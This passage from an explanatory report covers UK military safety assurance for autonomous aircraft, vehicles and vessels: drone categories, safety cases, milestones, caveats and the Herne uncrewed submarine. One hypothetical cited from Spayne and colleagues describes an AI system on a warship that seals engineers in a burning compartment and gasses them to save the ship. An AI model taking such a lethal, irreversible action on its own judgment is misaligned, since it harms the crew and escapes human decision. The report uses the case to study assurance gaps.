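The restriction also makes record-keeping somewhat less valuable for aircraft than for the driverless vehicle. In the earlier calculation, cheap records cut the cost of late assurance from 6 units to 2. If flight logs cannot count as evidence, the cost might fall only to 3. Keeping records would then be the cheapest policy when a project's chance of reaching service is between about 2% and 32%, compared with 1% to 48% before. Much of the record is unaffected, including hazard analyses, design decisions and results from the ground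 tests that fall outside RA 2370, all of which an aviation laboratory can collect without flying a formal trial.

The laboratory can avoid most of the waste by planning for escalation before the first flight. RA 2370 allows the approval board to set the conditions for escalation in advance. For the swarm, the condition might be ten flights without a change to the algorithm, or a request for data from a project team. The researchers could then fly the first 20 flights as 1X while they rewrite the algorithm. After that, they could stop to bring in the qualified people and agree how to count takeovers, then fly the other 20 as category 1. On the figures above, this would add 15 days to the campaign, compared with 35 days to fly those 20 again.

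## How do an aircraft's size, range and surroundings decide what safety case it needs?

The drones in the swarm experiment were too large to be classed as small, so a unit that wanted to field them would need a full Air System Safety Case. In general, the safety work a machine needs depends on how badly it could hurt people where it operates. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1600* (tenth issue, 2025) puts this criterion into numbers and sorts uncrewed aircraft into six groups. The smallest can fly after little more than a declaration, while the most dangerous need the same safety work as a crewed aircraft.

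The group depends on both the aircraft and how a unit flies it, so two units with identical drones can be in different groups, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Remotely Piloted Air System Manual*.

| Group | Weight | Distance from pilot | Height | Uninvolved people | Segregated airspace? | Safety submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open A1 | Under 250 g | In sight | 120 m | May fly over them, but not over dense areas | No | Declaration |
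| Open A2 | Under 4 kg | In sight | 120 m | 30 m away, or 5 m in a low-speed mode | No | Declaration |
| Open A3 | Under 25 kg | In sight | 120 m | 50 m away | No | Declaration |
| Specific S1 | Under 25 kg | Up to 2,000 m, out of sight | Manufacturer's limit | 50 m away, except at take-off and landing | Yes | Checklist |
| Specific S2 | Any | Any | Any | May fly over dense areas | Yes, when out of sight in UK airspace | Air System Safety Case |
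| Certified | Any | Any | Any | May fly over dense areas and carry people | Yes, unless it can avoid other aircraft after losing its radio link | Air System Safety Case and certification |

"In sight" means that the pilot can see unaided which way the aircraft is pointing, from no more than 500 metres away. Segregated airspace is reserved for particular users. The rule for A1 is inconsistent, because the main text gives it the same 30-metre distance as A2, but the summary table allows any distance and the article on A1 is titled "Fly 'Over' People". A unit that plans to fly over people should ask the Authority first.

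The Military Aviation Authority's *Notice of Authorized Amendment*, which introduced the tenth issue, listed S1 flights beyond 2 km among the changes, but the published rule kept the 2 km limit. A team planning a 2.5 km flight should assume that it needs S2 unless the Authority agrees otherwise.

An aircraft moves from S2 to Certified when the Military Aviation Authority judges that the remaining risk to life is too great without certification. The Authority takes into account the aircraft's size, the people below and the other traffic, but sets no fixed weight or distance as the threshold. It regards the risk from Certified aircraft as similar to that from crewed aviation, so it applies almost the same rules to both.

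### Why a simple risk assessment is not enough

Units must assess the risks of flying even small drones. Larger or longer-range aircraft also need a safety case under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205* (currently Issue 8) because their risks add up and interact.

A hypothetical 100 kg drone has a single engine that also drives its generator. The team's hazard list includes engine failure, in which case the pilot glides the aircraft to an empty field, and loss of the radio link, in which case the aircraft flies itself home. An engine failure defeats both precautions, because the generator stops too and the software switches off the radio to save the battery for the flight controls. The pilot can then no longer choose a field, and the aircraft cannot fly home without an engine.

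Small risks also add up. If a hazard list has 40 entries, each with a one-in-a-million chance per hour of causing a crash, every entry looks acceptable on its own, but together they would cause a crash about once every 25,000 hours. In a safety case, the team has to argue that the whole aircraft is safe, so it must address the total risk and the ways hazards can combine.

The safety case has a single owner at a time. While an aircraft is in development, the duty holder for the trial flying owns a separate case that covers only those flights. But a case for service might have to support worldwide flying in poor weather by any qualified front-line crew.

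### What each group has to submit

Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1604*, an endorsed checklist satisfies the safety case requirement for S1. In it, the unit describes its people, operations and aircraft. The headings include what the drone does when it loses its link, its known failure modes, any single fault that could bring it down, and the steps taken to assure its software. Reviewers should also test whether the claims, argument and evidence fit together, so the checklist is a small safety argument with fixed headings.

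A responsible officer, usually a lieutenant colonel or equivalent, is accountable for an S1 drone, which does not need a duty holder, a certificate of design or numerical design targets. Such an officer can manage risk to life only up to the S1 level. Above that, a duty holder or a contractor's accountable manager must take over.

S2 adds about a dozen requirements, including a safety case, an airworthiness strategy, approved design and maintenance organisations, a plan for controlling changes, and a release or permit to fly. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1605*, the level of assurance should be proportionate to the risk to life, and an applicant can argue that some of the usual requirements are unnecessary for its aircraft.

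Applicants for S2 can also use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation regulators. They work out the level of assurance their operation needs, then show that they meet the safety objectives for that level. The Military Aviation Authority accepts this evidence in place of a safety case report when it reviews the aircraft before registration. SORA does not cover aircraft that are armed, fly in swarms or drop objects, so a laboratory with a swarm has to write additional safety arguments.

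### The change in June 2026

Until June 2026, before flying even a small drone, most military units needed a letter from the Military Aviation Authority endorsing the drone's category, and the drone's type had to be on the military aircraft register. Small drones were spreading too quickly for the letter system to handle. Under the Authority's *Replacement of the Letter of Endorsed Categorisation model with an Operator Identification* (2026), a unit instead receives an identification number, which it displays on every small drone it flies.

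The new scheme removes the letter and the military registration for the Open groups and S1. A military unit that wants to fly in the Open groups declares that it understands the rules and has the right qualifications, instead of submitting the checklist. Once approved up to A3, it can fly any suitably marked drone under 25 kg without seeking approval for each model. S1 applicants must still submit the checklist, and a separate assurance organisation must endorse the application before the Authority approves it. The Authority checks a sample of those organisations' work instead of repeating it.

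Letters already issued stay valid until they expire or 30 April 2028, whichever comes first. Nothing changes for S2 or Certified aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority still listed the instruction as current in November 2026.

The scheme helps units that buy drones more than laboratories that build them. A drone must either carry a conformity mark, which shows that it meets a product standard, or be designed to similar standards. A self-built prototype that meets neither condition needs an exemption or a special clearance, and an assurance organisation must endorse the request first. Special clearances are meant for operations and the training for them, so a laboratory will probably need an exemption.

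### How rare does a crash have to be?

Only S2 and Certified drones have numerical safety targets, which the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1230* expresses per flying hour. The project's senior owner agrees the exact figure with the Authority, usually within these ranges.

| Aircraft | What the target limits | Maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| S2 drone | Uncontrolled loss of the aircraft | From 1 in 100 hours to 1 in 10 million |
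| Certified drone up to 5,670 kg | Each failure that could cause a death or the loss of the aircraft | From 1 in 1 million hours to 1 in 10 million |
| Certified drone over 5,670 kg | The same | From 1 in 10 million hours to 1 in 100 million |
| Military aircraft based on a large airliner | The same | 1 in 1 billion hours |

The airliner figure comes from accident records. Technical faults used to cause about one crash in 10 million flying hours, and engineers assumed that a large airliner had about 100 possible failures that could cause a crash. Dividing the crash rate equally among those failures gives one in a billion hours for each. A drone usually has fewer parts whose failure could cause a crash. The looser Certified targets are based on no more than ten such failures, which at one in a million hours each would add up to one crash in 100,000 hours.

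For S2, the target normally follows from the assurance level that SORA produces. At level n, the aircraft may have one uncontrolled loss in 10ⁿ hours, so level 2 allows one in 100 hours and level 4 one in 10,000. To demonstrate these rates with 95% confidence through flight testing alone, a team would need about 300 failure-free hours for level 2 and 30,000 for level 4. A research programme might manage 300 hours, but for level 4 it would have to rely mainly on analysing the design.

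An uncontrolled loss kills someone only if somebody is underneath, so a limit of one loss in 100 hours is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose the 100 kg drone loses control once in 10,000 hours, and each crash would kill anyone within an area of 200 square metres. Over a range with two people per square kilometre, the expected number of deaths per crash is 2 × 0.0002 = 0.0004, or one death in 25 million flying hours. Over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre, it is 0.6 per crash, or one death in about 17,000 hours, if buildings protect nobody. To be as safe over the town as over the range, the drone would have to crash 1,500 times less often, and moving the flight is far cheaper than improving the aircraft that much.

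These targets do not cover software. The Military Aviation Authority holds that engineers can't predict a failure probability for software as they can for a motor that wears out, so it asks them to follow good design practice instead. A drone can therefore meet its numerical target even if its learned route planner could fly it into a hangar without any hardware failing.

### From a netted hall to 100 kilograms

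A laboratory has built an 8 kg four-rotor drone with a learned planner that steers it between obstacles. The team first flies it in a hall, inside a closed net. RA 1600 does not apply to flights inside buildings, or in netted structures from which the aircraft cannot escape into the open air, so the team needs no category, operator number or segregated airspace. It still has to carry out a detailed risk assessment, and JSP 936 still applies because the planner uses AI.

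The exclusion has no weight limit, so the laboratory could also fly a 60 kg drone in the hall if the net would hold it. At 5 metres per second, the 8 kg drone has a kinetic energy of ½ × 8 × 5² = 100 joules. People have to stay far enough from the net that it cannot stretch into them. A net with an open side or no roof does not qualify, because a drone could escape and meet a crewed aircraft.

Tests in the hall can show whether the planner steers towards people, with little risk if dummies take their place. But the hall has no wind, and the radio link only has to reach across it. The results therefore support few claims about the next step, a flight of nearly 2 km along a military range.

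On the range, the drone is in S1. It carries 900 joules at 15 metres per second and flies out of sight. The team now needs segregated airspace, a pilot with practical training in flying out of sight, a lost-link procedure, and protection against collisions equivalent to that of a pilot on board. Because the laboratory built the drone itself, it probably needs the exemption as well. RA 1604 does not cover test flights, so the trial also comes under the rules on experiments and evidence in RA 2370.

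A laboratory can sometimes hire a contractor to do the flying. If the company owns the drone, flies it with its own staff and keeps it off the military register, civil aviation rules apply instead of RA 1600. But the Ministry of Defence cannot use a contractor just to get the easier regulator. A company that wants to fly small drones under the military rules has to justify why civil regulation would be unsuitable.

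The third aircraft weighs 100 kg, uses the same planner and flies well out of sight. At 40 metres per second it has 80,000 joules of kinetic energy, almost 90 times as much as the small drone on the range. Because it weighs more than 25 kg, it would be in at least S2 even if it stayed in sight. The laboratory now needs an aviation duty holder, a chief air engineer and an official responsible for the airworthiness of the design. It also needs a safety target, a place on the military register, a permit to fly and a safety case for the trial flights. The Authority expects to take up to 60 working days to decide on the category, or longer if it needs more information.

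The Military Aviation Authority suggests that an organisation expecting to expand its use of an aircraft may want to apply for the higher category at the start. This is good advice for a buyer with a firm plan, but a laboratory with no buyer yet can keep the design records that S2 would require and apply when somebody agrees to pay for the larger aircraft.

### Can weight and distance capture behaviour?

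All three steps used the same planner, and nearly all the extra assurance was needed because of weight and distance. A drone that followed a fixed list of waypoints would have needed much of it too.

RA 1600 permits autonomous operation in every group if procedures cover whatever the pilot is not directly controlling, including what happens if the link is lost. It defines an operation as autonomous when, outside emergencies, the pilot cannot intervene. JSP 936 uses a broader definition that also covers a drone that chooses its own route while a pilot stands ready to take over.

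The Authority used to be more cautious. Under its manual, which it was still reviewing when it issued the new rule, one reason to put a drone in the Certified category is that its procedures stop the pilot from directly controlling it throughout the flight. The tenth issue allows even a 200 g drone to operate that way in A1.

There is a good argument for relying on weight, because a very light aircraft can do little damage however its software behaves. A 249 g drone at 19 metres per second, for example, carries about 45 joules. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) makes this reasoning explicit. It assumes that Open aircraft have no design integrity, so their safety depends mainly on controls over how people operate them. For larger aircraft, DASA's approach resembles Britain's, with criteria for judging technical safeguards in the Specific category. *Certified Category UAS*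 explains that DASA certifies the largest aircraft in much the same way as crewed ones. However, in *DASR UAS Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), a proposal for a major update, DASA compared its rules with others and concluded that they were insufficient to manage the hazards of uncrewed aircraft. It planned to release new rules in July 2026.

Weight is a less reliable measure of danger when speed varies, and none of the British groups has a speed limit. A 10 kg drone at 40 metres per second has 8,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 24.9 kg drone at 19 metres per second has about 4,500. Units completing the checklist are asked to justify speeds above 19 metres per second and explain how they would minimise deaths. But applications for the Open groups have not had to include the checklist since June 2026.

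The 25 kg threshold can also distort a design. If a prototype weighs 24.8 kg, adding a 600 g parachute would push it into S2, which requires a duty holder and a safety case, so a team could easily decide to fly without it. The Authority can put an aircraft in a different category from the one requested, but only if it examines the application.

The 8 kg drone cannot get heavier in flight, but how far it flies depends on its behaviour. Its battery lasts half an hour at 15 metres per second, so it could travel 27 km, and only its software, its pilot or a separate safeguard would stop it at 2 km. The same applies to the height limit and to the 50-metre distance from uninvolved people. These limits protect people from a bad planner only if the planner cannot break them.

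There is a similar gap for swarms. RA 1600 sets weight limits for individual aircraft but not for a swarm as a whole. Ten 20 kg drones can therefore be in the same group as one, even though a shared software fault could bring down all ten at once.

The Authority also takes behaviour into account. It considers the reliability of the radio link and the crew's experience when it decides on a category. Under the June 2026 instruction, assurance organisations must look harder at requests that involve autonomy, swarming or experiments, and should normally recommend extra limits or evidence. These checks depend on reviewers' judgement and work best when a unit has to make a request. It is less clear what happens when a team with Open approval installs its own planner on a shop-bought drone, which then keeps its conformity mark but no longer behaves like the product that was given the mark. Routine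 checks cover software updates, but in the Open groups most of them happen after flying has started. A laboratory in that position should ask its assurance organisation before the first flight.

It can also make the distance limits hold regardless of what the planner does. The Military Aviation Authority suggests keeping aircraft back from the edge of segregated airspace or fitting an independent system that ends the flight. For the 8 kg drone, that system could be a separate receiver and a switch that cuts the motors. If the switch takes two seconds to act, the drone flies 30 metres before the motors stop. It then falls from 120 metres for about five seconds, travels up to 74 metres further forward, and lands within about 105 metres of where the system triggered.

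A parachute would make the landing gentler but less predictable. Descending at 5 metres per second, the drone would stay in the air for 24 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres per second would carry it 192 metres. Adding the 30 metres it travels before the motors stop gives 222 metres. The team could set the system to trigger at 1,750 metres, independently of the planner, which would leave a small margin inside the 2,000-metre limit.

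## At which milestones on the way into service must a safety case exist?

An aircraft's weight, range and surroundings determine what safety work it needs on the day it flies. They are less useful for planning a project, because the driverless vehicle weighs 300 kg both on its first outing and when it enters service. For equipment in general, the Ministry of Defence's procedure for project teams, SMP12, describes a safety case that grows throughout the project, with a new safety case report before each major decision.

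### Five reports before service

The Ministry of Defence expects at least five reports before a system enters service. The first supports the full business case, in which a project team asks for the money to buy a particular solution.

| Milestone | What the report must show | What that could mean for the camp vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Full business case | The team knows the safety issues and has a strategy for dealing with them | A comparison of driverless and remotely driven vehicles, and a plan for stopping for people |
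| System acceptance | The system reaches the agreed level of safety, or the team has found solutions where it does not | Results for every agreed posture, light level and surface |
| User trials | Risks to people and facilities are under control, even if manuals are unfinished and users only partly trained | An observer with a cut-off switch, and a short briefing for every soldier in the camp |
| Production | Manufacture does not reduce the safety achieved in the design | Proof that a new supplier's brakes still stop the vehicle on wet ground |
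| Introduction to service | Training, facilities and support are in place to keep the system safe | Trained maintainers, spare sensors and somebody to mow the grass |

A vehicle can pass one of these milestones and fail the next. For example, the safety case report for a five-day user trial can rely on the observer, who will not be there once the vehicle is in service. Major projects typically produce further reports for the outline business case, demonstration trials, the completed design, later changes in design or use, and disposal. SMP12 is guidance and mostly uses "should", so a team has some freedom to adapt this list.

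People sign a report to agree, endorse or authorise it. Those who agree it confirm that, as far as they know, it fairly describes the situation. Those who endorse it assert that it follows policy and good practice, and those who authorise it accept responsibility. Reviewers' powers also differ. The panel that examines explosives cannot keep a system out of service, while the authority for a ship can refuse to have the system aboard but cannot stop the rest of the Navy from using it.

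The business case is a weak point in this arrangement because the officials who scrutinise it read only a short summary of the safety case report. They are unlikely to learn from a summary that the vehicle's half-second response time is a guess. The project's safety committee, and its independent auditor if there is one, must find such problems.

A research team may work for years without a business case, and its first milestone is then likely to be a demonstration trial. Whether it needs a report for that trial depends on who takes part. The Ministry of Defence considers a report relevant only if the Ministry supplies people or facilities. If its officials only watch a company's trial, the company's own safety management covers them. A Dstl team driving a vehicle on an Army range would come within the procedure because Dstl is part of the Ministry. A company testing an identical vehicle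 in its own quarry would not, but ordinary safety law would still require it to protect its staff and visitors.

### Why the case starts with a concept

The safety case is meant to begin at the concept stage, when the Army may not have decided between a driverless vehicle and an improved trolley. The team has little technical data at first, so it analyses what the equipment must do. Carrying heavy stores through a camp puts a moving load among people, whatever steers it. From this, the team can justify a requirement that the equipment stop for people and identify which bodies will have to approve the vehicle.

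Starting then lets safety influence the requirements before a supplier has priced them. The Ministry of Defence accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case and wants teams to reach it before they spend much on a design that cannot be made safe. If a project is considering several options, the team starts with a generic case and develops a version for each. It closes the versions for rejected options but keeps them for reference.

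Some hazards are also much easier to avoid than to remove. If the designers build the battery into the frame, a recovery crew may be unable to take it out of a crashed vehicle. Laboratories face this problem early, because they scrap prototypes long before the production model reaches the end of its life.

An early safety case rests largely on assumptions. The Ministry recommends keeping them in a separate list, so that specialists can challenge them well before the report is due. For the camp vehicle, the list would include the assumed response time, braking rate on wet ground and number of people who cross the road each hour, all of which can be tested later.

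The size of the safety case should be proportionate to the system's complexity and risk. The team begins with a brief hazard analysis, going through the planned tasks and brainstorming what could go wrong. The amount of further work depends on the number of hazards, their severity and likelihood, and how long people will be exposed to them. SMP12 has no formula for the size of the case. Competent people inside and outside the project judge when the argument is strong enough to stop the analysis.

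### Going ahead with caveats

The Ministry of Defence allows a project to proceed past a milestone with some of its safety evidence missing, subject to caveats that limit how people may use the system until the evidence is available. The official with delegated responsibility for safety should first consider how users will learn about each caveat, who will enforce it, whether it adds to the danger, and whether caveats could interact.

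Interactions between caveats are easy to miss. Suppose the camp vehicles make 48 trips a day, spread over 12 hours. The detector has not yet passed its tests in poor light, so one caveat restricts driving to full daylight, which lasts 8 hours in winter. Another bans driving during the 3 hours when soldiers queue for meals. If the stores still have to arrive, the vehicles must fit 48 trips into 5 hours, or almost 10 trips an hour instead of 4. Each restriction is sensible, but together they more than double the hourly traffic at every crossing, so the camp would also need a limit on trips per hour.

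Enforcement matters just as much, because a tired soldier may forget a line in a manual, whereas a light sensor can prevent the vehicle from starting at dusk. The team should also plan how to remove each caveat through the normal reviews and approvals. For the daylight rule, the plan could name the trial that the retrained detector must pass. Without such a plan, a temporary restriction may last for years, and soldiers may begin to ignore it.

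Caveats cannot make every risk acceptable. If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable precaution, the project must refer it to two-star level (a major general in the Army). Any agreement to run the risk must be in writing and explain the circumstances that justify it, such as an overriding military need.

### What a contract has to require

SMP12 is addressed to the Ministry's own project teams. A supplier must follow Defence Standard 00-056 when its contract invokes it. The standard requires diverse evidence and a search for counter-evidence. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) describes it as goal-based, so a supplier must show that it has achieved safety but has some choice about how. The supplier can use civilian standards where they suit the system. Defence Standard 00-056 does not address AI directly, so the project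 team must also turn the relevant parts of JSP 936 into contract requirements.

The contract should state which issue of the standard applies. The 2023 issue appears to be the latest, but Barker and colleagues cite one dated 2022, and a supplier and customer could make the same mistake. The Ministry also expects the supplier and customer to agree what each safety case report will contain and when it is due.

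If a research contract omits the standard, the Ministry may end up with a working vehicle but no right to its safety evidence. Applying the whole standard to a six-month study could cost more than the study itself. A laboratory could instead require the hazard log, test records and details of the training data, and agree a price for a full safety case that it can order later.

The supplier often writes the safety case, but the Ministry of Defence's project owns it, even if the supplier changes. The Ministry tells suppliers not to write it alone, because users know things about daily operation that designers do not. The case should also cover the system's whole life, including parts outside the supplier's contract. If several companies have analysed hazards while competing for the work, the winner should receive all their analyses, because a losing bidder may have been the only one to identify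 a particular hazard, such as low sun blinding the camera.

### Why a readiness level is a poor trigger

A system's danger depends on who is near it as well as on its maturity, but its technology readiness level (TRL) measures only maturity. A simpler rule that required a safety case once a system reached, say, TRL 6 would therefore miss part of the danger. In the three invented cases below, the expected number of collisions is the driving time multiplied by the failure rate and by the chance that somebody is in the way.

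| System | TRL | Hours of driving | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance that someone is in the way | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype in a one-week trial with soldiers | 5 | 30 | 0.01 | 5% | 0.015 |
| Finished vehicle in an empty, locked laboratory | 8 | 30 | 0.0001 | 0% | 0 |
| Fifty vehicles in service for a year | 9 | 50,000 | 0.0001 | 5% | 0.25 |

A rule based on TRL 6 would require a safety case for the vehicle in the locked laboratory but not for the prototype, which has about a 1 in 67 chance of hitting a soldier that week. The most mature system also has the highest expected number of collisions, because fifty of these vehicles drive all year.

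A single level also doesn't show differences between a machine's parts. The camp vehicle might have a chassis at TRL 9 and a detector at TRL 4, and neither number describes the whole vehicle. A level may also not carry over to a new environment, since a detector's success in English camps doesn't show that it will work in snow.

Readiness levels still have some value in planning. A technology cannot reach level 7 without a demonstration in operational surroundings, where there are usually people, so people's exposure to a technology tends to increase as it matures. In the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), the Defence Maritime Regulator treats readiness as one risk factor among many, including a vessel's size, speed, payload, role and likely encounters with other people. A laboratory could similarly review its safety case whenever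 the machine will come near people not previously exposed to it.

### Handing the risk to an operator

That change is usually greatest when a developer hands a system to the people who will use it. During development, an official in the project team keeps the safety case and authorises its reports. The duty holder for in-service use will probably belong to the command that operates the system. For land equipment, the Ministry of Defence asks both to sign the safety case, and again whenever it is reissued. The duty holder can decide not to use the system. Following a regulator's advice does not pass responsibility to the regulator.

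Besides evidence that the vehicle passed its tests, the new owner needs a section of the safety case report written for operators. It should cover the permitted conditions, the main risks, and information that helps operators weigh safety against the needs of a mission. Research teams often don't write this knowledge down. For example, an engineer who has watched the vehicle for a year knows to stand clear when it pauses beside a wire fence, but a soldier new to the vehicle doesn't know this and may step in front of it.

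Handover can also come before a system is ready for general service. Barton reports in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy* that the agency, which buys the Ministry's submarines, handed over the 19-tonne uncrewed submarine Excalibur in December 2025. Excalibur was built as a technology demonstrator. When a command takes over an experimental system, the command's duty holder has to check which activities the safety case covers, because a case for sea trials does not cover a patrol.

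Under SMP12, if older equipment never had a safety case, the team carries out a safety appraisal instead, which draws on accident records, defect reports and users' experience. An appraisal would be a poor substitute for a safety case on a prototype that a unit has adopted informally, because there would be only a few months of experience to review.

### Can a duty holder answer for a machine's decisions?

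A duty holder who accepts a risk is supposed to understand it. Peter Spayne, a Royal Navy warrant officer and weapons engineer, has studied whether duty holders can realistically do so when machines make their own decisions. The Navy paid the tuition for his doctoral project at Cranfield University, which was due to run from June 2022 to June 2026. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, compares assurance methods from fields such as space, medicine and cars, and draws on 20 interviews with people from the Ministry and industry.

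The existing system divides safety into two parts. Engineers and equipment authorities establish that a machine is "safe to operate", while training organisations and commanding officers make sure that people "operate safely". Britain regulates road safety in much the same way, with a roadworthiness test for the car and a licence for the driver. When the car drives itself, mechanics do not know how to assess its driving decisions, and driving examiners do not know how to examine its training data.

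Spayne and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical fire aboard a warship. An AI system has information that a nearby fuel valve is leaking. It estimates that the engineers in the burning compartment can neither put out the fire nor escape before the flames reach the valve. It seals them in and floods the compartment with gas to remove the oxygen, killing them to save the ship. Equipment authorities could have certified the doors and the gas system, and the crew could have had excellent training, even if no one had assessed whether the software should make that choice.

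They therefore propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", for the decisions and the data behind them. Conventional checks on hardware, software and people would continue. A system would receive interim accreditation for a particular environment when it first deployed, and full accreditation after a long record of safe performance. The Navy could withdraw either at any time. Early in development, a go/no-go review would examine which functions need autonomy at all, given the cost of assuring them.

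Most interview participants confused automation with autonomy, although they knew systems such as the Phalanx gun in detail. Some developers had left out manual controls because they assumed their vehicles would never need a driver, then had to add them or abandon trials. Spayne and colleagues concluded that it was not yet viable to routinely buy systems meant to be autonomous for widespread use. They also noted that assurance costs had stopped earlier projects.

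Twenty interviews are enough to reveal that confusion, but they do not show that the proposed accreditation would work. The model was hypothetical when it was presented in 2024, and Cranfield University later described workshops to test it. A long safe record is also hard to build for rare decisions. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1% requires 300 correct decisions. A ship with two serious fires a year would take 150 years to reach that number. Twenty ships could reach it in seven and a half years if nobody changed the software. Full accreditation for such a system would therefore have to depend heavily on simulation.

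It is also unclear whether the gap calls for a new category. SACE already requires engineers to analyse a machine's decisions, and AMLAS covers its training data, so an ordinary safety case could include both. The duty holder would still need somebody qualified to judge that material. The shortage of such people, which the Ministry's AI officers reported in 2025, may be a bigger obstacle than the missing category.

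### Levels of control at sea

The maritime regulator still uses the two established categories, but asks for more evidence as software replaces human control. It uses an industry scale of levels of control, in which level 0 is a conventional crewed vessel, level 1 is direct human control, level 2 is remote control, and level 5 is full autonomy. The Ministry of Defence expects more evidence at higher levels and at greater distances from the operator. A remotely controlled boat in sight of its operator needs the least evidence, and a fully autonomous one out of contact needs the most.

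Project teams can talk to the regulator as soon as they know what kind of system they need. Once they know where and how it will operate, they apply to a registration committee, which decides whether it counts as a vessel or as equipment. Vessels must follow the international rules for preventing collisions, while the regulator considers equipment case by case. A vessel with a high or medium risk rating also needs certification for its key hazards. The rating can change between trials and operations, so the team must go back to the authorities when its plans change. The guide's latest version dates from August 2024, before the Defence Maritime Regulator's *Issue of DSA02-DMR Defence Maritime Regulations 2026 edition* (2025) brought a new edition of the underlying rules into effect on 1 January 2026.

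If an uncrewed vessel cannot comply directly with a rule written for crews, its team must show that it meets the rule's purpose at least as well. For example, if a boat uses radar, cameras and a remote operator instead of a lookout, the team must show that this combination detects other vessels as reliably as a competent sailor would.

A project can sometimes draw part of this evidence from earlier safety work. Woods and Crabb (2021) described a joint BAE Systems and Royal Navy project to convert the Pacific 24, an inflatable boat the Navy already used, into an uncrewed boat. Much of the original design stayed the same, so the new safety case built on the boat's existing safety cases and hazard logs. Those records are useful evidence about the hull and engine, but not about the software that decides when to turn.

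Barker and colleagues propose adding autonomy gradually, an approach they call "crawl, walk, run". A vessel starts at a low level of control, in a small area with strong outside safeguards. The operators relax these limits as evidence accumulates. For a hypothetical survey boat, the steps might look like this.

| Who controls the boat | Where it may go | Evidence needed for the next step |
|---|---|---|
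| An operator, by remote control | A closed harbour, in sight | The radio, steering and emergency stop work, and the software proposes safe turns without carrying them out |
| Software, with an operator ready to take over | A quiet channel, in sight | The team can explain every takeover, and replays show what the boat would have done |
| Software, with an operator monitoring by radio | A military sea range, out of sight | The boat stops or returns safely whenever it loses contact |
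| Software alone | Open water, in moderate weather | Results support a wider area or worse weather |

The software has to run in the background during the first step, because otherwise a hundred hours of remote control only show that the operator can avoid collisions. Progress may also be slow. If the boat meets three vessels a day on a collision course and each step requires 300 such encounters, each step takes 100 days at sea. The team would probably stage some encounters and simulate many more.

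Ian Groom, one of the paper's three authors, used to be the Defence Maritime Regulator, so the proposal reflects experience of what regulators accept. All three work for a consultancy. They illustrated their approach with a hypothetical vessel, so it still needs testing on a real programme. They present it as a source of evidence for a safety case and stress that the case itself is still necessary.

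Taking the steps in order suits research because each step needs a safety argument only for what the boat will do next, and the results help to support the argument for the following step. In the early steps, the last safeguard is a person who can intervene, but this works badly underwater because radio signals travel only a short way through seawater. A submerged vehicle can be out of contact from its first real dive, so its team has to limit the risk in other ways, such as short dives in enclosed water or a device that makes the vehicle float to the surface after a failure.

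### A submarine in eleven months

BAE Systems faced this problem with Herne, an uncrewed submarine that the company funded itself. Engineering work began in September 2023, and the vehicle made its first dive in Canada at the end of July 2024, according to European Security & Defence's *Growing affordable mass in the underwater battlespace* (2025). The company saved time by starting from a 12-metre, 8-tonne civilian design by the Canadian firm Cellula Robotics. BAE added its own control software, Nautomate, military equipment, and assurance for the whole system.

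In November 2024, Herne spent two weeks demonstrating a spying mission around a commercial port in southern England, in front of representatives from ten nations. It entered the harbour underwater, changed its route to avoid drag nets, raised a camera mast, classified ships and followed a small boat. BAE Systems planned to have a version ready for sale by mid-2026.

*The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) describes building an assurance case for a fast-paced demonstrator of this kind. The vehicle was very probably Herne, since the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *CfAA Assuring Autonomy Symposium* lists King as a BAE Systems engineer. If so, SMP12 probably did not require the case, because the company was spending its own money and the foreign and British officials at the port were there to watch.

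BAE Systems had good commercial reasons to do the work anyway. It had already announced when it would have a version to sell, and no navy could put the vehicle into service without evidence of its safety. In the earlier calculation, full assurance during research was the cheapest policy once a project had about an even chance of reaching service. A company that has decided to sell its prototype may well think its chances are better than even.

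The programme's design method also made an early safety case easier to produce. Its engineers used model-based engineering, which replaces many separate documents with a linked computer model of the system's parts, functions and connections. The assurance team tied its safety analysis to that model, an approach called model-based safety assurance, and used SACE to structure the questions raised by autonomy.

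With a linked model, engineers who replace a part can find everything that needs another look. European Security & Defence reports that BAE Systems gave Herne a better inertial navigation system, which works out a vehicle's position from its own movements. If the position error were 0.1% of the distance travelled, the vehicle would be 10 metres from where its software places it after a 10 km approach to a harbour, and 5 km away after 5,000 km without a correction. A linked model connects the navigation unit to the hazard of running aground, the requirement for position accuracy and the tests that support it. An engineer who replaces the unit can follow these links instead of having to remember where to search in separate documents.

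King and Nair knew about both methods but struggled to find evidence that anyone had used them on real systems, especially in defence, so they had to work out for themselves how to apply SACE. The next team should find this easier because it can start from their account. That account covers one programme and was written by the people who did the work, and there was no similar programme without an early case to compare it with. It shows that a team in a hurry can fit in a structured assurance case, but it doesn't show that the case made the project faster or the submarine safer.

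Moving from short demonstrations to long missions is the harder test. BAE Systems hopes to power later versions with hydrogen fuel cells, giving a submerged range of about 5,000 km at 3 knots, according to Naval News' *BAE Systems completes first Herne XLAUV in-water demonstrations*. At that speed the journey would take 37 days, compared with two or three days on the demonstrator's batteries. The vehicle would make its own decisions for most of that time, far from anyone who could help, so evidence from two weeks around a port covers very little of such a mission.

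BAE Systems has sought outside certification to help close the gap. The UK Defence Journal reports that Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, is assessing Herne against its code for uncrewed vessels and its rules for submersibles. No vehicle of this size has been certified under that code. RINA's *Herne XLAUV charts new certification course* reports that Lloyd's Register is also assessing the Nautomate software. In that article, BAE Systems describes assurance as part of the design from the start. A certificate would give a navy independent evidence about the vehicle and its software, but the navy's duty holder would still have to decide whether that evidence covers a 37-day mission in waters where an enemy may be trying to sink, capture or confuse the vehicle.

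## How does the United States move autonomous prototypes towards service?

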